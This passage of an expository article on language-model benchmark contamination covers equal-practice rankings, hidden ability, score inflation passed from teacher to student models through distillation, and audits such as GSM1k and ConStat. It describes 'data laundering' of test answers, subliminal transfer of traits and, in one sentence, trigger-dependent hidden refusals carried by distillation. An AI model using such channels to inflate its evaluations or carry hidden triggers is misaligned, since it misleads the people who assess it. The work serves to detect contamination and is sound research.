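This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for every combination of model and benchmark. The researchers then compared the rankings from different benchmarks using Kendall's tau. Two rankings agree on a pair of models if they put the same one ahead. Tau is the share of all pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

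Average tau rose from 0.52 when the researchers tested the models as they were to 0.76 after equal practice. This means two benchmarks typically disagreed on 24% of pairs of models before practice and 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed surprisingly often before practice, but their tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

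The improvement may somewhat overstate how much the method helps. Zhang and colleagues put no worked examples in their prompts, and base models often need a few to show them what kind of answer to give. Direct testing with examples might have produced better agreement with much less compute. But examples alone are not enough. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included five in every MMLU and GSM8K prompt and still found a large lead for newer models.

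Agreement also does not prove that the rankings are right. After practice, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with the computation used in pretraining. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so any sensible test will put most of the large ones above most of the small ones. A model that really was unusually good at mathematics for its size would make the rankings agree less, and training all the others on mathematics might hide its advantage.

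A check on new text supports the method. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted articles, forum posts and scientific papers from 2025, all more recent than the models. The base models' ranking on this measure before any practice largely matched their benchmark rankings after practice, with an average tau of 0.78. The benchmark rankings are therefore unlikely to be merely a product of the fine-tuning.

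The choice of practice material greatly affects scores on reasoning tests. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave one small mathematics model 1,000 practice examples from four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a sample of MATH problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

The researchers propose a version that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first attempts it many times, and the training rewards correct attempts. The model then does the same with the test questions, but without their answers, and the training treats its most frequent answer to each question as correct. Practising on the test itself may be less worrying than it sounds, because when the researchers used only half the questions for practice, the models did almost as well on the other half.

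Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several models that other groups had built by training it further in reasoning. Those models' reported scores averaged 27 points above the original's, but the difference almost vanished after every model had the same practice. One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. It is a student model trained on worked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. This is some evidence that distillation can teach more than familiarity with a kind of test, though all four benchmarks were mathematical.

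### Ability that the format had hidden

The same results also support the more favourable view that format practice corrects scores that were too low. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for the extra difficulties that a format adds. For example, a young child may fail a task only because they misunderstand the question.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether these demands hinder weaker models more. They gave 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, a more and a less demanding form of each kind of problem. In the demanding form of the grammar problems, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the easier form, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. For other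 problems, the model had to write an answer in the demanding form, while in the easier form they compared the probabilities it assigned to given answers.

Models generally did better on the less demanding form, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This interaction with size was statistically significant in three of the four kinds of problem. OLMo 7B, which was tested at ten stages of its training, showed signs of ability earlier on the less demanding form. In the Pythia models, however, the gap hardly changed with size.

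An easier test format may also demand less of the ability being tested. A model that can choose between two given answers to a reasoning problem may not be able to solve it, which matters to someone who wants a model to write solutions. Hu and Frank accept that the right method depends on what the researcher wants to know.

For MMLU, the case for hidden ability is strong. Without practice, models needed about as much pretraining as Pythia 6.9B to do better than guessing. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed only about as much as Pythia 410M, a model one-seventeenth the size. The practice questions came from other tests and, according to Wang and Heckel, were mostly about reading comprehension, so they can't have taught the models much law or chemistry. The case is weaker for GSM8K, because its practice problems required the same arithmetic that the test measures.

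Wang and Heckel's method provides better evidence for mathematics. The training included the correct answer to only one question, so a base model could improve mostly by more often giving answers it already tended to reach. They found a similar effect in medicine, where models at first scored poorly on a test of diagnosis from hospital records, but scored about as well as doctors after the same kind of practice.

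If format practice mainly removes an obstacle, a small model trained on synthetic exercises may have an accurate score while the scores of web-trained models of the same size are too low. Its lead over them would still be misleading, because their scores would understate their ability.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that the assumption behind the idea of hidden ability is often untrue. The assumption is that a model has a piece of knowledge and needs only the right way to express it. They followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of two Olmo models. Each fact appeared in six formats, including open, fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

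If a model stored each fact once, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it had learned to handle. But the expected fact was unavailable in 47.9% of cases for the smaller model and 50.3% for the larger. The exact figures depend on definitions, such as counting a model as able to handle a format once it reliably retrieved a quarter of the facts that way, which is a low bar. Some of the missing facts also became available later.

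Elhelo and colleagues also looked inside four other models for components that supported one fact in one format. In a typical set of results, on countries' official languages, switching off these components reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. So at least part of what a model learns about a fact is tied to how the question is asked.

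Facts that a model had learned to produce as answers carried over to most other formats in 40 to 90% of cases, compared with 3 to 42% for facts it could only recognise. A multiple-choice score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will answer open questions, even after plenty of practice. Huang and colleagues' example, in which the MMLU score rose but the TriviaQA score did not change, fits this pattern.

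### What equal practice cannot correct

Train-before-test measures what a model can do after practice, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. That is the right measure for a company choosing a model to adapt, and safety evaluators also use fine-tuning to estimate dangerous capabilities. But a company that will use a model as it comes needs to know how it performs without that practice, because any failure to follow the required format will also affect its users.

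It is also unclear how well a ranking by potential applies beyond short answers. Of the 24 benchmarks, 22 are multiple choice, and the other two require a brief fact or a number. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that base models' scores on common knowledge tests were only weakly related to their results on HealthBench after fine-tuning. HealthBench marks open-ended answers about health. The knowledge-test scores came from direct testing, so the finding is a reason to distrust direct testing, but it does not show that rankings after multiple-choice practice would have predicted HealthBench results any better.

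The method also requires either the model's parameters or a fine-tuning service, which outsiders often lack because some commercial developers offer neither. It needs training questions too, and many newer benchmarks come without them. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to use a lower learning rate for Qwen 2 and four other models because their accuracy fell at the usual one.

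Measuring how well a model predicts recent text avoids both test formats and practice questions. Across 31 models, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between average benchmark score and the number of bits a model needs to encode each character of new text. The method requires the probabilities a model assigns to each token, and it suits only base models, because fine-tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. It could also be unfair to a model trained on textbooks, which has had little practice predicting messy web pages.

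Giving every model the same practice doesn't remove the advantage of memorised answers, so a difference in scores that remains afterwards can come from contamination as well as ability. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a 200-question test after practice, but one has also memorised the answers to 50 of the questions. It gets all 50 right and 60% of the other 150, for a score of 70%. Giving both models more practice on different questions would leave the 10-point difference in place. Training on semantic duplicates of test questions gives a similar advantage, which remains unless the other models' practice happens to include those duplicates.

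### Textbook-trained models

Neither of the two large studies included a phi model. The nearest test of a model trained entirely on synthetic text is in *It's All Training* (2026), from a team led by the French company Pleias. The team generated nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and trained a 600-million-parameter model on them. It also trained two models of the same design on ordinary text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational documents.

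At first, neither of the ordinary models could give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. The team therefore fine-tuned both, but not the synthetic-data model, on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions. The ordinary models still trailed the synthetic-data model by 16 to 17 points on 22 multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on eight open-ended ones. The team, which made the synthetic data, concludes that the data's advantage is "not only one of format".

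The multiple-choice result does not establish this. The synthetic-data model averaged 42%, so the other two must have averaged about 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options. They may have learned much of the material but not how to answer by choosing a letter. They may also have been too weak for practice to help, since their pretraining used about as much computation as that of the weakest models that beat guessing on MMLU after practice in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study. Scoring the options by probability, without letters, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

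The open-ended tests are better evidence because a model does not have to pick a letter. Even so, the models had very different amounts of practice. Questions and answers made up most of the synthetic-data model's pretraining, while fine-tuning added only 0.2% to the computation used to train each of the others.

Phi-1 overtook StarCoder on HumanEval only after it was fine-tuned on 880,000 exercises that StarCoder had not been trained on. The obvious experiment would be to fine-tune StarCoder on the same exercises. WizardCoder, a version of StarCoder fine-tuned on machine-written programming tasks, outscored phi-1. Its tasks differed from phi-1's exercises, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that StarCoder would have stayed ahead with similar practice.

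## Test knowledge passed from teacher model to student model

Developers who search a student model's training data for test questions may overlook the teacher, which may have trained on the test. Such a teacher may generate text close to a test question, as GPT-3.5 may have done when it wrote exercises for training phi-1. In several experiments, however, a student's score rose even though nothing in its training data was related to the test.

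### Text and probabilities

Suppose a teacher answers a multiple-choice question with the letter C. A student that trains on the teacher's text gets only the C. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) proposed training on the teacher's text for machine translation, with the teacher's translations replacing the original ones. A student that trains on the teacher's output probabilities gets a probability for each option, which might be 70% for C and 25% for B, and it gets such probabilities for every token.

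These extra figures can teach a student about things missing from its data. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a small network learned to read handwritten digits from a larger network's probabilities, using training images that included no 3s. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 996 after a correction for its bias against the answer "3". It had presumably learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

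A teacher's probabilities can pass on memorised answers as well as general patterns such as the shape of a 3. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had GPT-2, a small language model, memorise 6,000 strings of random numbers, each with one of 1,000 randomly chosen labels. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the strings. Students trained on half of the strings labelled 52% of the other half correctly, and those trained on 80% labelled 65% of the rest correctly. Guessing would get 0.1% right.

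A simpler model in the same paper shows how this is possible. The teacher multiplies each of 1,600 input numbers by its own weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. It can memorise random yes-or-no labels for about 3,100 items. Each total gives an equation in the 1,600 weights, so a student can solve for all the weights from the totals for 1,600 items. It can then reproduce the memorised labels of the other 1,500 items without having seen them. A yes-or-no answer reveals much less about the weights than a total does.

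Text reveals less about a teacher model than its output probabilities do, because each word is usually a single random draw from them. A large number of draws gives a rough idea of the probabilities.

Text on unrelated subjects may also carry test knowledge, because a language model uses many of the same parameters for different tasks. Training a teacher on a test can therefore slightly change what it writes about other subjects. If a student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did, training on this text may change them in a similar way, so that the student picks up some of what the teacher learned. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) describes the best-known example, in which a teacher instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls as well.

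### The first demonstration

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) were the first to show, in *Data Laundering*, that a benchmark score can pass from teacher to student in this way. They trained a teacher on the test questions of GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. A student that never trained on GPQA questions then learned to match the teacher's numerical scores for the answer options on 20,000 questions from either MedMCQA (medical exams) or RACE (reading comprehension).

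The student was a two-layer version of BERT, a language model from 2018. After ordinary training on either source, it scored 25.8% on GPQA, about the same as guessing. After learning from the contaminated teacher, it scored 73.9% with the medical questions and 69.2% with the reading questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, scored 59.4%. A two-layer BERT is very unlikely to understand graduate-level science, so almost all of the gain must be inflation.

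The effect was hard to remove. With only 500 medical questions, the student still scored 49%. When each student taught the next, the fifth student scored 72%.

The researchers also replaced parts of the medical questions with meaningless characters:

| Student's training questions | GPQA Diamond score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original questions and answer options | 74.7 |
| Original questions, random characters as options | 56.6 |
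| Original questions, identical options | 50.0 |
| Random characters throughout | 49.0 |
| The same character throughout | 28.7 |

Random guessing on 198 questions would often match the last result, though Mansurov and colleagues count it as above chance too. Every item in that run was identical, so the teacher's output was always the same and the student had almost nothing to learn from. Random characters are also meaningless, but they vary between items, so the teacher's output could vary too.

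This set-up was unusually favourable for transfer because the teacher had scored 95% on the test and the student had the teacher's exact scores for thousands of multiple-choice questions. Larger and newer students picked up less. Llama 3.2 3B reached 39%, and some of that may have been real ability.

### Unrelated answers and number sequences

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, October 2026) tried training data unrelated to a test. They fine-tuned two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, to answer GPQA or ARC-Challenge questions with a single letter. Each teacher then answered 3,000 general questions from Dolly, a public set of instructions, and continued 3,000 short lists of random numbers.

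Students trained on either this text or the teacher's probabilities for it, which gives four channels. In each family, one student was a copy of the teacher from before its benchmark training, and the other was a smaller model. The table shows the four students' average score.

| Student's training data | GPQA Diamond (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.25 | 72.74 |
| Number sequences, text | 29.42 | 75.09 |
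| Number sequences, probabilities | 28.15 | 74.66 |
| General answers, text | 31.06 | 75.90 |
| General answers, probabilities | 31.06 | 75.24 |

The GPQA teacher had seen the evaluation questions, because it trained on all 448 questions in the main GPQA set, which include the 198 in Diamond. The researchers reshuffled the options, so remembering the letter of the correct answer would not have helped. The ARC teacher saw only the 1,119 training questions, so a student's gain on ARC cannot come from leaked test answers. It is closer to the effect of training on the test task indirectly, through the teacher.

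The GPQA gains are small when counted in questions. Before distillation, the students answered 52 of the 198 questions correctly on average, while guessing would give 49 or 50. They answered 58 correctly after training on the text of number sequences and between 61 and 62 after training on general answers. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, or six questions, for one such score and can be as much as 4.5 points, or about nine questions, for the difference between two. Even the largest gain, Gemma-4B's rise from 58 correct answers to 71, is only about one and a half standard errors.

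Of the 16 combinations of student and channel, 15 scored higher on GPQA than before, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But all the students answered the same 198 questions, and the researchers trained each of them only once, so this is much weaker evidence than 16 independent experiments would be.

### The clean-teacher comparison

A student may also improve just from more training. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B in the same four ways with a clean teacher, which had no benchmark training. The table shows the change in the student's score, in points.

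| Channel | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, test-trained teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, ARC-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General answers, text | 0.00 | +5.05 | −0.77 | +7.25 |
| General answers, probabilities | −0.50 | +3.54 | −1.02 | +6.66 |
| Number sequences, text | +2.02 | +3.54 | −2.56 | +6.31 |
| Number sequences, probabilities | +2.02 | +3.03 | +1.96 | +5.46 |

General answers from the clean teacher did not raise the student's score, so the whole 5.05-point gain seems to depend on the teacher's GPQA training. Number sequences from the clean teacher raised the score by 2.02 points, compared with 3.54 points for those from the GPQA-trained teacher. The difference of 1.52 points is three questions, far too few to show that number sequences carried knowledge of GPQA.

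The ARC evidence is much stronger because the test has nearly 1,200 questions. When trained on number sequences as text, the student of the ARC-trained teacher scored almost 9 points higher than the clean teacher's student, a difference of about four standard errors. The teacher clearly passed something on through the numbers, but it had never seen the test. It may have passed on some science, or just the habit of answering with a letter.

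The Gemma students' ARC scores hardly changed. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the students had little room to improve, since Gemma-4B already scored 89.4%. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher had no improvement to pass on, since it scored 88.6% after its ARC training, slightly less than before.

The GPQA teacher also trained on 250 GPQA questions outside Diamond, so even a large difference from the clean teacher on GPQA would not prove that students had inherited answers to the test questions. A teacher trained on only those 250 questions would be a better comparison, because it would have had similar training without the test answers.

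### What text seems able to carry

Dubiński and colleagues provide clearer evidence that text can pass on a skill. They trained a teacher model to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a student trained on answers from a teacher without the counting training scored 26.6%. When the researchers trained a different set of the student's parameters, it reached 59.8%. The test had 3,300 items and the results were averaged over three runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

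The student could already count letters, though unreliably. In another experiment, the teacher learned the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which no model could have known beforehand. The student trained on text learned only the format. All its answers consisted of four whole numbers, up from 0.1% before training, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average. A student trained on probabilities learned part of the pattern, and its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs.

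The answer to a particular test question is more like the random network than like letter counting, unless the student already partly knows it. Text from a teacher trained on the test is therefore more likely to pass on a format or a general skill than a set of memorised answers. In Mansurov and colleagues' 2026 study, hidden refusals that depended on a trigger in the prompt also transferred far less through text than through probabilities.

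In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that students scored higher on GSM8K and MATH after training on number sequences from a teacher trained on GSM8K's training questions. The gains were much smaller when the teacher had trained on solutions containing random numbers or solutions to the wrong problems. Dong and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from the answer format.

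However, number sequences may not reliably transfer what a teacher model has learned to a student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that number sequences transferred animal preferences only when researchers trained a small set of added parameters. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, as Mansurov and colleagues (2026) did. Dong and colleagues did find transfer when the whole student model was trained, but they used ordinary written answers instead of numbers. This is another reason to take the GPQA gain from general answers more seriously than the gain from number sequences.

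Ordinary distillation also seems to pass on few memorised passages. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found 1,955 web passages that a teacher had memorised but a model of the student's size, trained without a teacher, had not. The student, which learned from the teacher's probabilities on the same web text, had memorised only 18 of them. But a passage counted as memorised only if the model could reproduce 50 tokens exactly, and choosing the right answer to a four-option multiple-choice question takes far less information.

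Students trained on the teacher's text inherited 2.7 times as many of these passages, perhaps because the teacher sometimes wrote them out. Text can thus be the riskier channel when the teacher's output contains memorised material. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) likewise found that translation models trained on a teacher's output memorised more of the original training data than same-sized models trained directly on that data.

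### Auditing the teacher as well

Even a perfect search of the student's data, by wording or by meaning, cannot rule out this kind of transfer, because the data may contain no test questions. An auditor also needs to know what the teacher and any earlier teachers in the chain trained on. For example, Olmo 3's training data contained about half of the ZebraLogic test, so Olmo 3 would be a poor teacher for a model to be tested on ZebraLogic, even if the student's own data contained none of the test.

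Few developers publish what was in a teacher model's training data, but questioning the teacher may provide some clues. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's responses to some inputs can sometimes reveal whether others were in its training data.

The risk also depends on how closely the teacher and student are related. Subliminal learning seems to work best between copies of the same model, though *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences passed through number sequences even between models with different architectures. Dong and colleagues found that such transfer was weaker and less consistent for preferences. phi-1 was trained on text from an unrelated model, so hidden signals are probably a smaller concern for it than exercises that resembled HumanEval questions.

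*Data Laundering* recommends choosing teachers whose training data is public, and using private benchmarks to prevent deliberate cheating. Outsiders checked MMLU's questions for mistakes, but they cannot do this with a private benchmark. Developers who control the teacher can instead train a version of it without the test questions and compare the two teachers' students. They should do so with the full amount of data, because a small pilot could easily miss an effect. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with animal preferences, the intended animal stood out from all the alternatives in 2 of 16 cases when students trained on 1,000 number sequences, and in 14 of 16 when they trained on 40,000.

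## Comparing old tests with newly written ones

Outsiders rarely know what a model and its teachers trained on, but they can test the finished model on new questions. A benchmark's answers don't help a model with newly written questions, no matter how those answers got into the model. If a model does worse on new questions than on equally hard old ones, the drop is an estimate of its score inflation.

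Equal difficulty matters even more when testing models than when testing students. School researchers compare gains over several years, so if an audit test is always 5 points harder, the difference cancels out. Researchers seldom have a model's scores from before the preparation began, so they subtract its final score on the new test from its final score on the old one. A new test that is 5 points harder will then make every uninflated score look inflated by 5 points, and one that is 5 points easier will hide that much inflation.

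### A second GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new test of 1,205 problems designed to match GSM8K. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies human-written data to AI developers, and paid people about $180,000 to write, solve and check the problems. In one, a street performer breaks three $3 guitar strings a week, and the question is how much he spends on strings in a year.

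Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent a new one that took the same number of steps, without using a chatbot. The team requested problems with each number of steps in the same proportions as in GSM8K, counting steps by the calculations in the official solutions. Someone else then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final audit. Models do worse when the numbers are large, and the new answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the sizes match.

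The team then ran three checks. In the first, 19 people tried to spot the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. This suggests the new problems are no harder, but with so few solvers, a modest difference in either direction would have been easy to miss.

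In the third check, models older than GSM8K, which cannot have trained on it, scored about the same on both tests. This is weak evidence that the tests are equally hard, because a model that fails nearly every problem will fail harder ones too. GPT-2 XL, for example, solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k. The main results are better evidence, because many capable models did about as well on the new problems as on the old.

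### Which drops are larger than chance

Both scores contain sampling error, because each test is only a sample of the problems that people might have written. If a model solves a share p₁ of n₁ old questions and p₂ of n₂ new ones, then

**standard error of the drop = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)**

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026). For a model that solves 60% of both tests, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.24/1,319 + 0.24/1,205), or about 2 points. A drop is significant by the usual standard if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.8 points for this model. For a model that solves 90%, the threshold is 2.3 points.

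Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, showing each one five worked examples from GSM8K's training questions. They repeated the test with a second prompt, which took its examples from elsewhere and worded the answer differently. The table gives a selection of the results, in percentages and percentage points, with standard errors for the first prompt. A negative drop means the model did better on GSM1k.

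| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Standard error | Drop, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-medium-4k | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
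| Phi-3-mini-128k | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1 | 55.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 |

With the first prompt, 17 of the 63 models had significant drops. Chance alone would produce one or two. It would also produce one or two equally large rises, and there were two. (The paper's own p-values are half as large as the usual ones, because they count only drops.)

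All six Phi models dropped, by 3.8 points on average. Mistral's ten models dropped by 2.3 points on average, and Mistral Large was the only one that did not drop. Only one of the ten had a drop that was significant by itself. The pattern across a family is more convincing than any single result, though ten related models answering the same questions are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

With the second prompt, the Phi models' average drop shrinks to 2.3 points, and Phi-2's drop of 3.4 points is no longer significant. But Llama 2 70B also did relatively better on GSM1k with that prompt. Phi-2 dropped 5.5 points more than Llama 2 70B with the first prompt and 4.7 points more with the second. Comparing two models of similar strength seems to give a steadier estimate than looking at one model's drop, probably because whatever makes one set of questions slightly harder affects both models.

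Automatic marking can also distort the drop in score between an old test and a new one. DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, presumably because the marking program failed to recognise most of its answers to the first. Its score on GSM1k was 3 points higher than on GSM8K with the first prompt and 6 points lower with the second.

Even if the whole 6.3-point drop came from an inflated GSM8K score, Phi-2 kept nearly nine-tenths of that score on problems it could not have memorised. It solved just over half of them, scoring only 4 points below Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

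The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, showed little or no drop with the first prompt, but their training data may still have included test questions. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a random share m of the test. Memorisation then raises its score by m × (1 − p). Phi-2's 6.3 points would correspond to memorising about 13% of GSM8K. If GPT-4o had memorised as much, its score would have risen by less than 1 point, too little for this comparison to detect. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that strong models learn enough arithmetic that leaked questions don't matter. They point out that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned only its largest model's training data.

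### Memorised questions or practised ones

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the probability each model assigned to GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to drop more on the new test, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and some models did not fit the pattern at all. Llemma, a mathematics model whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned the test questions a high probability but hardly dropped.

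Math-Shepherd was the opposite case, with one of the largest drops even though it assigned the questions fairly low probability. Its developers trained a Mistral model using rewards, based on synthetic data, for each correct step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rewards taught the model how to reason through GSM8K problems, even if the problems themselves never appeared in the training data. They add that a drop could also occur without leaked questions if developers collect training data that resembles a benchmark or choose the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

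Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, adds that imperfect matching could also produce a drop, if GSM1k is harder in some way that nobody measured. To check for this, Braun proposes training a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their text alone. If it succeeds, the questions differ in ways that the human checkers missed. Braun also recommends that benchmark creators hold back a random share of the questions from the start, so that the public and secret questions differ only by chance and nobody needs to write a matching set years later.

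However closely a new test matches an old one, comparing scores on the two can't detect the effect of practice on a predictable type of question. GSM1k's writers deliberately imitated GSM8K, so a model that has practised thousands of GSM8K-style problems is equally well prepared for both tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised older models' GSM8K scores by 22 points with such practice. It would probably have raised their GSM1k scores by a similar amount, so comparing the two would have shown little or no inflation. That result would be correct if the target ability is solving short word problems about everyday arithmetic. For a broader ability, such as using arithmetic in a long report or a spreadsheet, GSM1k is the wrong audit test.

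### GSM1k after 2024

Zhang and colleagues published only 50 of the problems. They promised to release the rest once three open models of different origins had scored 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. They also kept some finished problems out of the test, in case the test problems leaked through the companies whose models they had tested.

Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, gives later GSM1k results. People marked the answers this time, so a correct answer in the wrong format still counted. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2%, nearly 13 points more than under automatic marking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 96.6%, and Llama 3.1 405B was the only open model above 95%. The leaderboard lists no GSM8K scores marked in the same way, so it can't be used to tell whether the models' GSM8K scores are inflated.

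GSM1k is now public on Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*, so it is no longer a safe audit test for new models, which may have trained on it. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes GSM1k as having no chance of appearing in training data. Its researchers used the test because the general-purpose SDAR-Chat models had beaten their own reasoning models on GSM8K. The SDAR-Chat models scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K and 2 to 7 points less on GSM1k. At that level the standard error is about 1.3 points, so chance could explain a 2-point drop but not a 7-point one. If GSM1k had leaked into the models' training data, their GSM8K scores would be inflated by more than these drops.

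### ConStat: allowing for difficulty

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, avoid the need for equally hard questions by using other models to measure the difficulty. Their method has four steps:

1. Give about 20 other models both the public benchmark and a reference test of the same skill.
2. Match the scores by rank, so that the tenth-best score on one test corresponds to the tenth-best on the other, and draw a smooth curve through the pairs.
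3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's public score from its reference score, and subtract the prediction from its actual score.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with random samples of the models and questions, to see how much the result varies.

In one example, a model scores 72% on the public benchmark and 60% on the reference test. Other models that score 60% on the reference test typically score only 37% on the public benchmark, so the estimated inflation is 35 points, rather than the 12-point difference between the model's own two scores.

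To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues trained 61 models on halves of benchmarks or on paraphrases of them. They measured the true inflation as the difference between a model's scores on the two halves. ConStat detected 98% of the cases, and its estimates followed the true values closely, with an r² of 0.94.

The result of any audit test, including ConStat, depends on the reference test. If the reference test is a paraphrase of the benchmark, ConStat detects whether a model has memorized the exact wording. New questions of the same type show whether a model does better on the published ones, and a different benchmark shows whether the skill extends beyond one type of question. None of the reputable models checked failed the test with paraphrases. With new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral 7B's GSM8K score appeared to be inflated by about 8 points.

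The Phi models did not show significant inflation with these new questions. This differs from the GSM1k result, though not by much. The only contaminated model that ConStat missed in this part of the GSM8K validation was a version of Phi-2 whose true inflation was about 5 points, so it could easily miss an effect of 6 points. Dekoninck and colleagues also warn that a model probably does better on questions it wrote. The Phi models may have the same advantage, since the earlier ones were largely distilled from GPT-4, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report*.

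With MathQA as the reference test, the estimate was 36 points for Phi-2 and 16 for Phi-3-mini. These high figures are hard to interpret because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while the MathQA test required an immediate choice between options. A small model that has learned to reason in steps would do much better on GSM8K for that reason alone, and the researchers think this is the likely explanation.

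ConStat also measures inflation only relative to other models. If all the models have had the same practice, the predicted score already includes the effect of that practice, and the estimated inflation will be near zero. Researchers who study schools have the same problem when every school coaches its pupils equally.

### Changing the numbers or the wording

Writing 1,205 good problems is slow and expensive, so many researchers alter existing ones. For example, in the GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks, changing the number of eggs laid each day from 16 to 21 changes the answer from $18 to $28. A model that has memorised "18" will now be wrong, but one that has memorised the steps will still be right, even if it could not have worked them out. A good score on altered numbers is therefore weaker evidence against memorisation than a good score on GSM1k.

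The GSM-Symbolic benchmark turns GSM8K problems into templates that a program fills with new values. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o each scored about 90% on GSM-Symbolic and similarly on GSM8K. So these models had not merely memorised the GSM8K answers.

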